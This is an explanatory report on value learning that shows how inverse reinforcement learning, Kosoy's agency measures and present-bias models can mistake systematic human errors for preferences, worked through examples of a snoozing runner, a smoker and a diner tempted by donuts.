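# Systematic human errors that value learners misread as preferences

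## How a value learner gets from behavior to preferences

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from their behavior, ratings or statements. It produces a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person values them. Navigation software contains a value learner if it infers from past trips how drivers trade speed against scenery. So does the training process that turns people's ratings of chatbot answers into a score for new answers. People do not always choose what they value, because they make systematic errors such as putting off work that matters to them or acting on false beliefs. A spurious value is one that a learner infers from behavior that an error produced.

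Designers infer the utility function from behavior because they cannot write it down themselves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), repeats an example from earlier work on training robots, which is that nobody has a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. Behavior is also plentiful. Machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans point out on the AI Alignment Forum that any record of what people do is potential data, from history books to Facebook's click logs. A utility function can also guide choices that a copy of past behavior would not cover. Someone who knows how a driver weighs time against hills can recommend a road the driver has never taken. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of recommends routes this way in Google Maps. Its developers fitted route preferences to 110 million trips,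 and the recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the noise-based model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a reward that its programmers have defined. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behavior. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The reward function in this literature plays the same role as the utility function in this report.

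The learner starts with a candidate utility function and a description of what each action leads to. It uses these to compute a policy, which specifies what a person with that utility function would do in each situation. It then calculates how probable the observed actions are under that policy. In the Bayesian version, the probability of a utility function U after the learner has seen a series of actions is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of each action given U. Candidates that make the observed actions more likely therefore gain probability relative to the others.

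Strict optimality fails almost at once as an account of real people. A commuter who cycles on four mornings and takes the bus on the fifth, in the same weather, has no single best option unless the two are exactly tied. The usual remedy is to assume that people choose better options more often, and that their departures from the best choice are random. A learner built on this assumption is a noise-based learner, and its standard formula is

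P(a) = exp(β·V(a)) / [sum of exp(β·V(b)) over all available actions b]

Here V(a) is the value of action a under the utility function, including its later consequences. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. The formula is called Boltzmann rationality, softmax or logit. Economists used it well before computer scientists did, and Rawat and Rust trace it to Daniel McFadden's work on discrete choice in the 1970s. It is also the standard model of human raters in chatbot training. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the ratings.

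With two options the arithmetic fits on a line. Suppose that the commuter cycles on a share p of mornings and takes the bus on the rest. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, which leaves

p/(1−p) = exp(β·[V(cycle) − V(bus)])

and therefore

V(cycle) − V(bus) = ln(p/(1−p)) / β

If the commuter cycles rather than taking the bus on 80 mornings out of 100, the difference in utility between the two is ln(4)/β, or about 1.39/β. An even split gives zero, and 99 mornings out of 100 give about 4.6/β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) notes that choices determine only the product of β and the scale of the utilities, so doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction. Only the ratio between differences is therefore meaningful. If the same commuter chooses the train over the bus on 60 mornings out of 100, that difference is about 0.41/β, so the preference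 for cycling over the bus is about 3.4 times as strong, whatever the value of β.

Many rules favor better options, but Pitis derives the exponential one from the condition that the odds of choosing one action over another should depend only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. With three or more actions, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, and only an exponential turns sums of differences into products of odds in this way. The condition is open to doubt when options resemble one another. Pitis imagines eleven equally good chatbot answers, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The exponential rule predicts that a person will pick one of the paraphrases about 91 percent of the time, though a person might well see only two distinct answers.

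### Random and systematic error

Random slips do little harm to a noise-based learner. If the commuter sometimes boards the bus out of absent-mindedness, those mornings make the preference less clear, but cycling remains the more frequent choice as long as the commuter values it more. With β set to 1, a hundred mornings with 80 percent cycling give an estimate of 1.39 for the difference in value between cycling and the bus, with a standard error of about 0.25. Ten thousand mornings reduce the standard error to 0.025. A wrong guess at β also does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that a learner with the wrong β still ranks policies in the correct order if everything else is right.

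A systematic error pushes choices in the same direction every time. Suppose the commuter would, on calm reflection, rather cycle, but gives in to the warm bus on most cold mornings and so cycles on only 30 out of 100. The formula now returns ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, which indicates a preference for the bus. More data only makes this estimate more precise, though it has the wrong sign. The standard error falls from 0.22 after a hundred mornings to 0.02 after ten thousand.

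Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats errors as random noise infers that this person values smoking, because otherwise it would have to explain thousands of cigarettes as separate accidents.

A nearly right model of a person does not always yield nearly right values. Skalse and Abate prove this for the discount rate, the rate at which a person gives less weight to later rewards. If the learner assumes a rate that differs at all from the true one, there are utility functions for which its answer is nearly unrelated to the truth. The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate allow that a learner might avoid them by considering only a restricted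 set of utility functions.

### Two alternatives to the noise model

It is still common in interactive systems to assume that people act rationally, with some randomness. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say outright that this assumption is false. They cite violations of rationality that psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented since the 1970s. There are two main ways to avoid the assumption.

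An agency-based learner looks for a simple utility function that the person's behavior serves unusually well compared with random behavior, rather than judging whether each choice was probably the best one. If someone changes buses twice and reaches a library ten minutes before it closes, that is evidence that the library was the goal, because random bus rides would almost never get them there in time. This makes the method fairly tolerant of clumsy choices along the way, but it can mistake an error for a preference when the person carries out the error competently. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may still know every shop that sells cigarettes after midnight, and the learner could treat their success at getting cigarettes as evidence that they want to keep smoking.

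The other alternative, an explicit error model, keeps the formula for choice and adds a specific error to it. The error might be a parameter for how much extra weight a person gives to the present, or a description of the person's false beliefs. The learner then infers the error and the utility function together by finding which combination makes the observed actions likely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example, though it studies the choices of language models rather than people. Its formula includes a fitted bonus for repeating the previous action. Without this bonus, the learner would mistake a tendency to repeat actions for a preference for the repeated action.

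Steinhardt and Evans simulated two value learners observing Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper. One learner treats departures from rational choice as random noise, and the other also allows for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to the present. Working lowers her utility by 1 unit, finishing brings her an unknown reward, and each day of delay slightly reduces that reward. A fully rational Alice would therefore do the work on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice waits until the last day. After she has waited for six days, the noise-based learner assigns a very high probability to the reward being worth less to her than the work. When she finally does the work, its estimate returns roughly to where it began, because it can now explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. The second learner never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the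 paper.

An error can even help the learner if the learner models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that short-sighted people's behavior varies more with what they want than a perfect planner's does, and so reveals more about what they want. But somebody has to choose the right error to model, and Ho and Griffiths describe the psychological literature as a long list of mistakes, each tied to particular situations, with little guidance on which will dominate in a new one. Some people also do not fit a fixed model, because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who can assume only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero can learn which option is best, but has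 no guarantee of learning how much better it is than the rest.

### Good predictions, wrong values

A value learner observes only actions, and very different utility functions can predict the same actions, so accurate prediction can't settle which model is right. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue in 2000. For instance, a utility function that assigns every outcome the same number makes all behavior optimal. Rawat and Rust give a less trivial case, in which an action's utility is the logarithm of how often a person performs it in a given situation. This utility function reproduces the observed behavior perfectly, but it implies that people value each thing they do for its own sake, exactly to the extent that they do it, with no goals beyond it.

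A value learner can predict a person's behavior well while misreading their preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that concludes this person loves boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A learner that understands the plan but has some detail of it slightly wrong may well do worse. Steinhardt and Evans agree that a closer look at how the person works would reveal the plan and so favor the learner that understood it, but they reply that simpler models have predicted better in the past. For years, language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models built around it.

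In this case a change of circumstances would expose the mistake, because the person would no longer want to do the boring task if offered a shortcut to the goal. But Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or assumes that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well in many hypothetical situations. They still consider it wrong, and a standard learner would not discover the error even with unlimited data on what he would do. Economists make a similar distinction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that fitting a model to people's preferences does not analyze their welfare unless there is independent reason to think the fitted numbers represent what people value.

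### What can mark a choice as an error

If the choices themselves do not separate error from value, something else has to. Five kinds of evidence recur in the literature.

- Commitment devices are steps by which a person restricts or penalizes their own later choices. A student who asks a friend to change the password to a game until the exams are over has gone to some trouble to make playing impossible, which would be odd if playing were simply what the student valued most.
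- Choices made in advance can conflict with choices made on the spot. Evans and colleagues use the standard example of a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the same person wants the $100 at once. The reversal reveals an inconsistency, though not which of the two choices was the mistaken one.
- Regret after the fact counts against a choice, but weakly, since people also regret sensible gambles that they happened to lose.
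- Statements such as "I want to quit" are the most direct evidence and the easiest to fake. People may say what sounds respectable.
- Changes after correction are especially useful for false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe in the drug, or may want its side effects. If they stop on learning the facts, the belief was probably behind it.

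Steinhardt and Evans also suggest, more generally, that choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period reflect their values better than quick choices do. They consider turning this idea into a safe and workable algorithm an unsolved problem.

None of this evidence is decisive, because people can dispute whether a choice is an error. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), standard welfare economics equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the coherent preferences that their choices reveal. Behavioral economists instead look for the preferences that people would endorse under better conditions, free of mistakes and lapses of self-control. A standard welfare economist could reply to Steinhardt and Evans that a man who would smoke in every situation anyone can describe does value smoking, whatever he says about it. Ho and Griffiths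 review other research that explains many supposed biases as a sensible use of limited time and attention.

Researchers disagree even about what the noise term means. In the economists' version of the formula, Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything the person cares about. In early Bayesian work on inverse reinforcement learning, the same term stood for mistakes. Explicit error models have the same ambiguity, and researchers have proved that behavior cannot resolve it without further assumptions. For example, a model could fit the same bonus for repeating the last action to a person stuck in a habit and to a person who likes routine.

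## Inferring a utility function from how well it is pursued: a runner who snoozes

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a way to build an agency-based learner. Her method calculates how rarely random behavior would match a person's success, and uses the result to judge which utility function the person probably has.

### The score and the penalty for complexity

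The learner takes a candidate utility function U and the policy that the person actually follows. It then asks how likely a randomly drawn policy is to do at least as well by U as the person's own. The score g is

g(U) = −log2 Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the person's policy]

If half of all random policies do as well, the score is 1 bit. If one in 1,024 does, it is 10 bits. Kosoy gives this definition in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, though in terms of losses rather than utilities. She later made it part of a proposal for an AI that would identify its user and pursue the user's goals. There the probability of each candidate is

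P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the person's policy]

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes U. Taking logarithms turns this into g(U) − K(U) plus a constant, so each extra bit of description has to buy at least one extra bit of score.

Without the K penalty, the learner could always choose an absurd utility function that assigns 1 to following the agent's exact policy and 0 to everything else. Everyone would pursue such a function perfectly, and so would a table. The penalty removes these functions because a program for one must describe the whole policy. This is also Kosoy's reply to the researchers Armstrong and Mindermann, who argue that behavior alone cannot reveal a utility function.

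### Ten mornings and six preparations

This example is invented, and its calculations are not Kosoy's. A person sets an alarm for a run on ten mornings, snoozes on eight and runs on two. At any other time of day, they would say they want to run. For simplicity, the policy covers only these ten mornings, and a random policy is a fair coin flip each morning between running and snoozing, which gives 1,024 equally likely sequences.

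Of these, 56 contain at least eight snoozes (45 with exactly eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten). "Values snoozing" therefore scores log2(1024/56), or 4.19 bits. "Values running" scores only 0.02 bits, because 1,013 of the sequences contain at least two runs. With β set to 1, the noise-based learner also assigns snoozing a higher value than running, by ln 4, or 1.39.

An agency-based learner should be good at using evidence of planning, but so far the person has shown none. Suppose that on the evening before the first morning they also had six chances to prepare for running, such as buying shoes and choosing a route, and took all six. A random policy flips a coin for each of these too. Each candidate utility function gives one point for every step or morning of the kind it values. The middle column of the table shows the scores before any penalty for complexity.

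| What the person values | Score if the steps are separate from the runs (bits) | Score if a run requires all six steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Snoozing | 4.19 | 0.02 |
| Running | 0.02 | 6.02 |
| Preparing | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Running and preparing | 0.74 | 6.02 |
| Preparing and snoozing | 8.90 | 1.60 |

The highest-scoring utility function describes a person who loves getting ready for runs and loves staying in bed. If the runner wants to run, this is a spurious value. The complexity penalty is unlikely to help, since "preparing and snoozing" takes about as long to describe as "running and preparing". With equal penalties, the learner assigns "preparing and snoozing" about 286 times the probability of "running and preparing". The penalty could tip the balance toward "preparing" alone if including snoozing adds more than 2.90 bits, but hardly anyone prepares for runs for the sake of preparing.

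The learner fails here because its model does not connect the shoes with the running. The right-hand column adds that connection, so the person can run only after taking all six steps and otherwise stays in bed. A random policy completes the preparations only once in 64 tries, so it rarely achieves even two runs, whereas nearly any random policy keeps the person in bed. "Values running" now scores 6.02 bits and "preparing and snoozing" only 1.60. An accurate model of what leads to what can therefore let the learner infer the true value, even though the person snoozed on most mornings.

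The fix is fragile, though. Someone might value staying in bed only on mornings when they could have gone running. This odd value scores 10.19 bits, about 4.2 more than running, so the learner rejects it only if its description is at least that much longer. After a hundred mornings with eighty snoozes, the lead grows to almost 31 bits, while the description stays the same length. More data strengthens the case for the spurious value, as it did for the noise-based learner.

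### Which random policies, and the 2023 version

These scores also depend on the assumption that random policies flip coins. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* leaves the mix of random policies open, but suggests one that makes policies with short descriptions, such as "always snooze", more likely. In a crude mix of this kind, a quarter of the random policies always snooze, a quarter always run and the rest flip coins. With this mix, snoozing scores 1.85 bits over the original ten mornings and running scores 0.43, so snoozing's lead shrinks from about 4.2 bits to 1.4 even though the person did the same things.

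The simpler policies are preferable because they prevent an absurd result. With coin flips, a utility function that rewards one exact policy gains a bit of score for every yes-or-no choice the person makes, but its description never needs to be longer than a complete description of the person's brain. Over a long enough life, this absurd function would have the highest score. A mix that favors short descriptions prevents this because the probability it gives the person's own policy does not keep shrinking as the choices accumulate.

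In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a 2023 overview of her research program, Kosoy replaces the random draw with description length. She calls the new version the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a given utility function and set of prior beliefs about the world, ADAM is calculated by taking the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the person and subtracting the length of the description of the utility function and beliefs. The person's agency is the largest difference for any such pair. It is high when a goal is easy to describe but hard to pursue as well as the person does. Kosoy interprets it as roughly the number of bits in the description of a policy that contribute to its agency. She also lists variants that keep the random draw but favor simple policies, and does not know whether they always give nearly the same answer.

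Under ADAM, by contrast, snoozing scores around zero or less, because the program "always snooze" does better at snoozing than the runner and takes only a few bits to write. Running has the same problem, since "always run" is just as short, and so is "take all six steps and then run". ADAM therefore doesn't infer that the person loves either snoozing or running.

The method would make the mistake again if the snoozing took skill. For example, the runner might have a running partner and get out of each appointment with a new excuse that fits the weather, the partner's mood and the excuses already used. A program that stayed in bed as successfully would have to be much longer than the description "values staying in bed".

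The measure can also give a low score to a program that plans well. One commenter on the agenda pointed out that a short program can be very good at pursuing a goal if it searches through possible plans for an astronomically long time. Kosoy replied that she knew of the problem and regards this form of ADAM as a toy model. A more realistic model would count computing time as well as length.

### Measures of agency since 2024

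Several newer measures also compare behavior with chance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning to measure how strongly a policy is directed at a known utility function, or at any member of a set of them. A policy that minimizes a utility function scores as high as one that maximizes it. Since the runner either runs or snoozes every morning, avoiding runs is the same as seeking snoozes, and "values running" and "values snoozing" would get equal scores. The measure could show that the person's mornings are not random, but a value learner would need something else to determine which of the two the person values.

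*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares picking a policy uniformly at random with picking a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. In biology, *Cognition all the way down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) measures intelligence as the base-10 logarithm of the effort a random walk would take divided by the effort the organism uses. An amoeba that reaches its target with a thousandth of the effort of random wandering would score 3.

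These measures are useful for detecting that something is pursuing a goal, or for assessing how efficiently it does so. Their definitions contain no separate term for systematic error, so a value learner can't use them to determine whether the person would endorse the goal.

### Why Kosoy expects irrationality to drop out

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the objection that people are too irrational to have utility functions "deeply unconvincing". She suspects that much of the research on irrationality would not replicate. Her main argument is that people recognize irrational behavior as irrational, and that learning about it changes what they do unless it is too minor to be worth the effort. She therefore attributes irrationality to some combination of limited computation or information, error terms that vanish in the relevant limit, and random noise or other effects outside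 the person's "cognitive algorithm", rather than to a fundamental fact about what people prefer.

Limited computation does not explain the snoozing very well, because the runner doesn't need to think hard to see that staying in bed means missing the run. Limited information might explain some of it, if the runner underestimates how good they will feel afterwards. In that case, a few reminders of past runs should get them out of bed more often, which a learner could check.

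Whether the error vanishes depends on which limit we consider. It doesn't vanish with more mornings of data. If the runner keeps snoozing at the same rate, the score for snoozing rises from 4.19 bits after ten mornings to 30.7 after a hundred. Perhaps the relevant limit is one where the person's capacity to reason keeps growing, and a runner with unlimited capacity would always get up. The record of mornings provides no evidence for or against this.

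Pure noise also explains the snoozing poorly. If the runner were equally likely to run or snooze, eight or more snoozes in ten would happen about 5 percent of the time, but eighty or more in a hundred would happen less than once in a billion. Kosoy's category includes more than noise, and grogginess seems a good candidate for an effect that interferes with the runner's reasoning without being part of it. But someone has to supply the learner with that information. A learner built with an account of how grogginess distorts choices at six in the morning contains an explicit error model, and most of the effort has gone into building that model rather than into the measure of agency.

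The claim that people change when they learn of an error is the easiest to test. Suppose someone shows the runner the tally, and the runner moves the alarm across the room and runs on eight of the next ten mornings. The full twenty mornings now include ten runs and ten snoozes, so each candidate scores 0.77 bits with coin flips as the baseline. The spurious value has lost its lead but is still tied with running, because the formula gives the uninformed mornings as much weight as the informed ones. To get the right answer, the learner would need an extra rule that favors choices made with better information, as Steinhardt and Evans suggest.

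The runner might also look at the tally, feel bad about it and go on snoozing. Kosoy's argument would then imply that the snoozing is either too trivial to fix or not an error. That conclusion seems unwarranted, because plenty of people complain about the same habit for years and keep giving in to it even though they know how often they do.

Kosoy's second argument does not depend on people correcting themselves. Anyone who asks whether an AI is good for someone already assumes that the person has more or less well-defined values. She compares this with the sun's center of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. This is a reasonable defense of looking for a utility function, but it does not show that the one with the best score is the right one.

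### How much a perfect measure could recover

Even in theory, Kosoy expects the method to recover a utility function reliably only from highly agentic policies, because "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock". Part of the reason is that description length depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which matters little if the scores run to many thousands of bits. In the runner example, where the scores are 8.90 and 6.00 bits, the shift could easily determine which candidate is chosen.

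Kosoy wants an AI that adopts a person's goals and pursues them much better than the person does. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that the inference is presumably close to perfect only when the person's behavior is already optimal, which leaves nothing to improve. With anyone less capable, mistakes in the inferred utility function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. Kosoy proposes giving the AI advantages that the person lacks, such as additional observations and actions or faster computers. These would help the runner only if the AI had first inferred the right goal. If it had inferred that the runner wanted to snooze, they would make things worse.

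Even optimal behavior would not fully determine a utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be locally equivalent, meaning that around any possible history one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. After a reader questioned this, she agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". Setting a utility function to zero after an action that the policy never takes leaves the same policy ideal. For instance, if the runner never considers running at lunchtime, their behavior may be compatible with many values for a lunchtime run. An AI looking for better ways to help the runner would need to know which value is correct, because the most useful suggestions are often things the person has never tried.

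Kosoy listed several possible repairs, including restricting the utility functions to those that depend only on what the person observes and not on what they do. A reader later found a counterexample to that version as well. It uses two utility functions that reward an unbroken streak of one observation. Each further step cuts the shortfall from a perfect score to half its previous size under the first function and to a third under the second. The same policy is best for both, although some gambles are worth taking under one and not the other. Because that policy is very simple, it has a low agency score, so some version of the conjecture may still hold for highly agentic policies.

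Real people are far from that limit, and they share many of their errors. In a critique of Kosoy's proposal for an AI that identifies and serves its user, Martín Soto worries that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable framework to separate what people truly agree on from the quirks of their civilization. Soto thinks acting on those quirks could have awful consequences, but grants that the right theory of preferences should discard them and assumes Kosoy is aware of the difficulty. A learner might flag snoozing as a possible error if one runner does it far more than other people who buy running shoes, but that comparison won't help if nearly all of them snooze.

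## Present bias: the diner who stops at the donut store

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, which makes people abandon plans when it is time to act. It could explain why a runner buys shoes in the evening but stays in bed in the morning, and it has a standard mathematical form that a learner can fit to behavior. Evans and colleagues explicitly modeled this error and tried their model on a simulated diner who sets out for a vegetarian cafe but ends up eating donuts.

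### Three ways to discount the future

People discount a reward when they give it less weight the later it comes. In exponential discounting, a reward t days away has the weight γ^t, where γ is a fixed number no greater than 1. Each extra day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion, so a person choosing between $100 on one day and $110 on the next makes the same choice whether the first day is today or a month away. Only exponential discounting guarantees what Cheung (2024) calls time consistency, meaning that the passing of time alone does not change what a person prefers.

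Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. This can lead someone to prefer $110 on one day over $100 the day before when both are far off, then switch to the $100 when it is due. With k at an exaggerated 1 per day, the $100 and $110 are worth 3.2 and 3.4 thirty days in advance, but 100 and 55 on the day the $100 is due.

Beta-delta discounting, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, models present bias as one extra discount applied equally to all later rewards. A reward today has full weight, and a reward t days away has weight b·δ^t, where δ represents ordinary patience and b is the present-bias factor. If b is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, and smaller values mean a stronger bias. Economists write this factor as β, but β already stands for the reliability of choices in the noise-based formula.

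Suppose the discomfort of a run is worth −6 units of utility at the time and the later benefit is worth 10, with b = 0.5 and δ = 1. The evening before, both lie in the future, so the run is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2. In the morning the discomfort has full weight, and the run is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, less than the 0 from staying in bed. One positive value of running therefore explains both the preparing and the snoozing, and the learner doesn't need to infer that the person loves both for their own sake. These invented numbers can also match the frequencies. With a reliability β of 1.39, the runner gets up on 20 percent of mornings, but would choose the run 94 percent of the time if they decided the evening before.

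### Naive and sophisticated planners

Present-biased people also behave differently depending on whether they are naive, meaning they don't foresee their own bias, or sophisticated, meaning they foresee it and plan around it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercise one step after that have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset. After joining, however, the person values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1 and would rather go home.

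A naive person buys a gym membership but then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person predicts that they wouldn't exercise, so they never join. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same utility function and discount the future at the same rate.

A noise-based learner would probably infer that the sophisticated person cares little about fitness, because nothing this person does looks like a mistake. The naive person at least gives some evidence of caring about fitness by paying for a membership, even though it goes unused. Foresight can therefore make a value harder to detect, unless the person also has access to a commitment device.

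### Inferring what the diner prefers

Evans and colleagues placed their diner on a grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. The shortest way to the cafe runs past the donut store that is slightly farther from the start. A naive diner who prefers the cafe takes this route but gives in to temptation and stops at the donut store. A sophisticated diner with similar preferences takes a longer route that avoids it. A rational diner who preferred the cafe would have kept walking, and one who preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer store, so the naive diner's path would be a poor choice for either.

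Each restaurant provides an immediate utility on arrival and a delayed utility one step later, so the model can represent temptation as a large immediate utility followed by a disappointing delayed one. Suppose donuts bring 10 and then −4, the cafe brings 4 and then 12, and k is 1. At the start, the cafe is seven steps away and worth 4/8 + 12/9, or 1.83, while the nearer donut store is four steps away and worth 1.33. The diner sets off for the cafe. One step from the other donut store, with the cafe still three steps away, donuts are worth 3.67 and the cafe only 3.40. A sophisticated diner would accept a nine-step route around that store, because the cafe would still be worth 1.49 at the start.

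With these invented numbers, the naive path appears only if the cafe's delayed utility lies between 7.5 and 13.3. Below that range, the diner goes straight to the nearer donut store, and above it, the diner walks past the donuts. Evans and colleagues' learner similarly infers from the naive path that, if the diner is naive, the cafe must be worth more than the donuts, but not too much more.

The learner considers many possible diners. Each is a combination of utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about them, a type (naive, sophisticated or free of present bias), a discount parameter k and a noise level. Evans and colleagues spread the prior probability evenly over a bounded range for each component. Because the learner infers all the components together, evidence about one changes what it infers about the others. If the diner knows all the relevant facts, including whether the noodle shop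 is open, the two main explanations for the naive path are that the diner's choices are very noisy and that the diner is naive and prefers the cafe.

In one case, the learner observes three episodes. The diner eats donuts in two and takes the detour to the cafe in the other, yet the learner assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the diner preferring the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise, which makes its predictions of future choices vague. Evans and colleagues also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 54 percent (±7 points) inferred a preference for the cafe.

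A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about three to two, so an AI that booked the cafe on this basis should expect to be wrong about two times in five. The human figure is compatible with an even split. People also know that donuts are a common temptation, and they might have answered differently if the restaurants had been called A and B. Their judgments were clearer in another experiment, where 120 people first saw two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the naive path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour, ahead of a taste for variety, long walks or donuts.

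The 0.59 also rises if the learner initially assigns heavy noise a lower probability, because noise is the main rival explanation for the detour. It would presumably fall without the detour, since the other two episodes both end in donuts.

### What an agency-based learner would infer

Evans and colleagues did not test an agency-based learner, so we can only reason about how it would score the diner's possible preferences. A preference for the cafe would score zero from the naive path alone, because the diner never reaches the cafe and every random walk does at least as well. A preference for donuts would get a positive score, but a lower one than if the diner had gone to the nearer store.

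Over all three episodes, the preference the learner infers depends on the street plan. Suppose a random walker has a 10 percent chance of ending an episode at a donut store and a 2 percent chance of ending it at the cafe. Eating donuts at least twice in three episodes then scores 5.2 bits and reaching the cafe at least once scores 4.1, so the learner infers a preference for donuts. If the chance of reaching the cafe were only 0.5 percent, reaching it at least once would score 6.1 bits and the learner would infer a preference for the cafe, even though the diner's preferences were the same.

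This learner might also misread the detour. The detour is a poor choice under a utility function that rewards arriving quickly, so the learner might infer that the diner loves long walks. It could interpret the detour correctly if its description of the world included the diner's weakness near donut stores but, as with the runner's grogginess, that would amount to an explicit error model.

### Procrastination or waiting for a better day

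The learner on the grid had the street layout and the length of every route. In ordinary life, an observer seldom knows how burdensome an action is for someone on a given day, so present bias is hard to distinguish from a sensible decision to wait.

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who has to complete a task before a deadline. The task's payoff, which can be negative, varies from day to day. The observer can't see it, but knows that every day's payoff comes from the same distribution and knows exactly how likely the person is to act on each day. They prove that the observer still can't learn anything about b. Whatever b is, the person never becomes less likely to act as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any such pattern fits any b, including 1, if the hidden payoffs have the right distribution, whether the person is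 sophisticated or fully naive. A time-consistent person may also put a task off, because it could be easier tomorrow.

In one of their examples, a driver has ten days to pay a parking fine before a $5 penalty. A time-consistent driver and a present-biased driver with b = 0.7, who face different distributions of hassle, have chances of paying on each day that differ by less than 1 percent. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, Alice put off her tedious paper until the last of nine days. If the tedium varied and the learner could not observe it, the learner would have similar trouble telling whether she delayed because of present bias.

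An analyst can estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the hidden distribution of payoffs, but the result depends heavily on the shape chosen. Heidhues and Strack imagine a time-consistent person with five days to act, whose payoff each day is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1. Analysts who know the mean and spread of these payoffs but assume a different shape estimate the present-bias parameter b at 0.56 to 0.82, although its true value is 1. If they assume a bell curve, the model fits so well that a realistic amount of data would not expose the mistake.

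Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a related result for sophisticated people who make a series of choices. For any b and δ, some utility function reproduces the choices exactly. They also show that to identify b and δ, at least up to a finite number of candidates, the observer needs at least three periods and two comparisons between situations in which an option has the same utility now but different consequences later. In their application, a change in the price of a rival margarine does not affect the immediate utility of buying a given brand, but it can still affect the choice, because today's purchase builds brand loyalty that matters at next week's prices. For the runner, the observer might compare two equally cold mornings, one of them shortly before a race.

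With two periods, such comparisons identify only the product b·δ, which is how much the next period counts relative to the present. A third period can separate the factors, because b applies only once, however long the delay, while δ applies again with each further period. But Abbring and colleagues find that realistic samples give a precise estimate of the product and much less precise estimates of each factor. They suggest relying more directly on cases where people reverse an advance choice when the time comes, and on people's demand for commitment devices.

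However, reversals are weaker evidence of present bias than they look. In a classic experiment, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20 percent did so when they could choose again on the day. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with no present bias could produce this pattern. In their example, each person has an 80 percent chance of slightly preferring the unhealthy snack on the day, by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of feeling so full of rich food that they prefer the healthy one by 5. Anyone who does not yet know how they will feel should choose the healthy snack in advance, because its expected benefit (0.2 × 5) is greater than that of the unhealthy one (0.8 × 1). If 38 percent of people do not know in advance how they will feel and the rest do, about half choose the healthy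 snack in advance and 20 percent choose it on the day.

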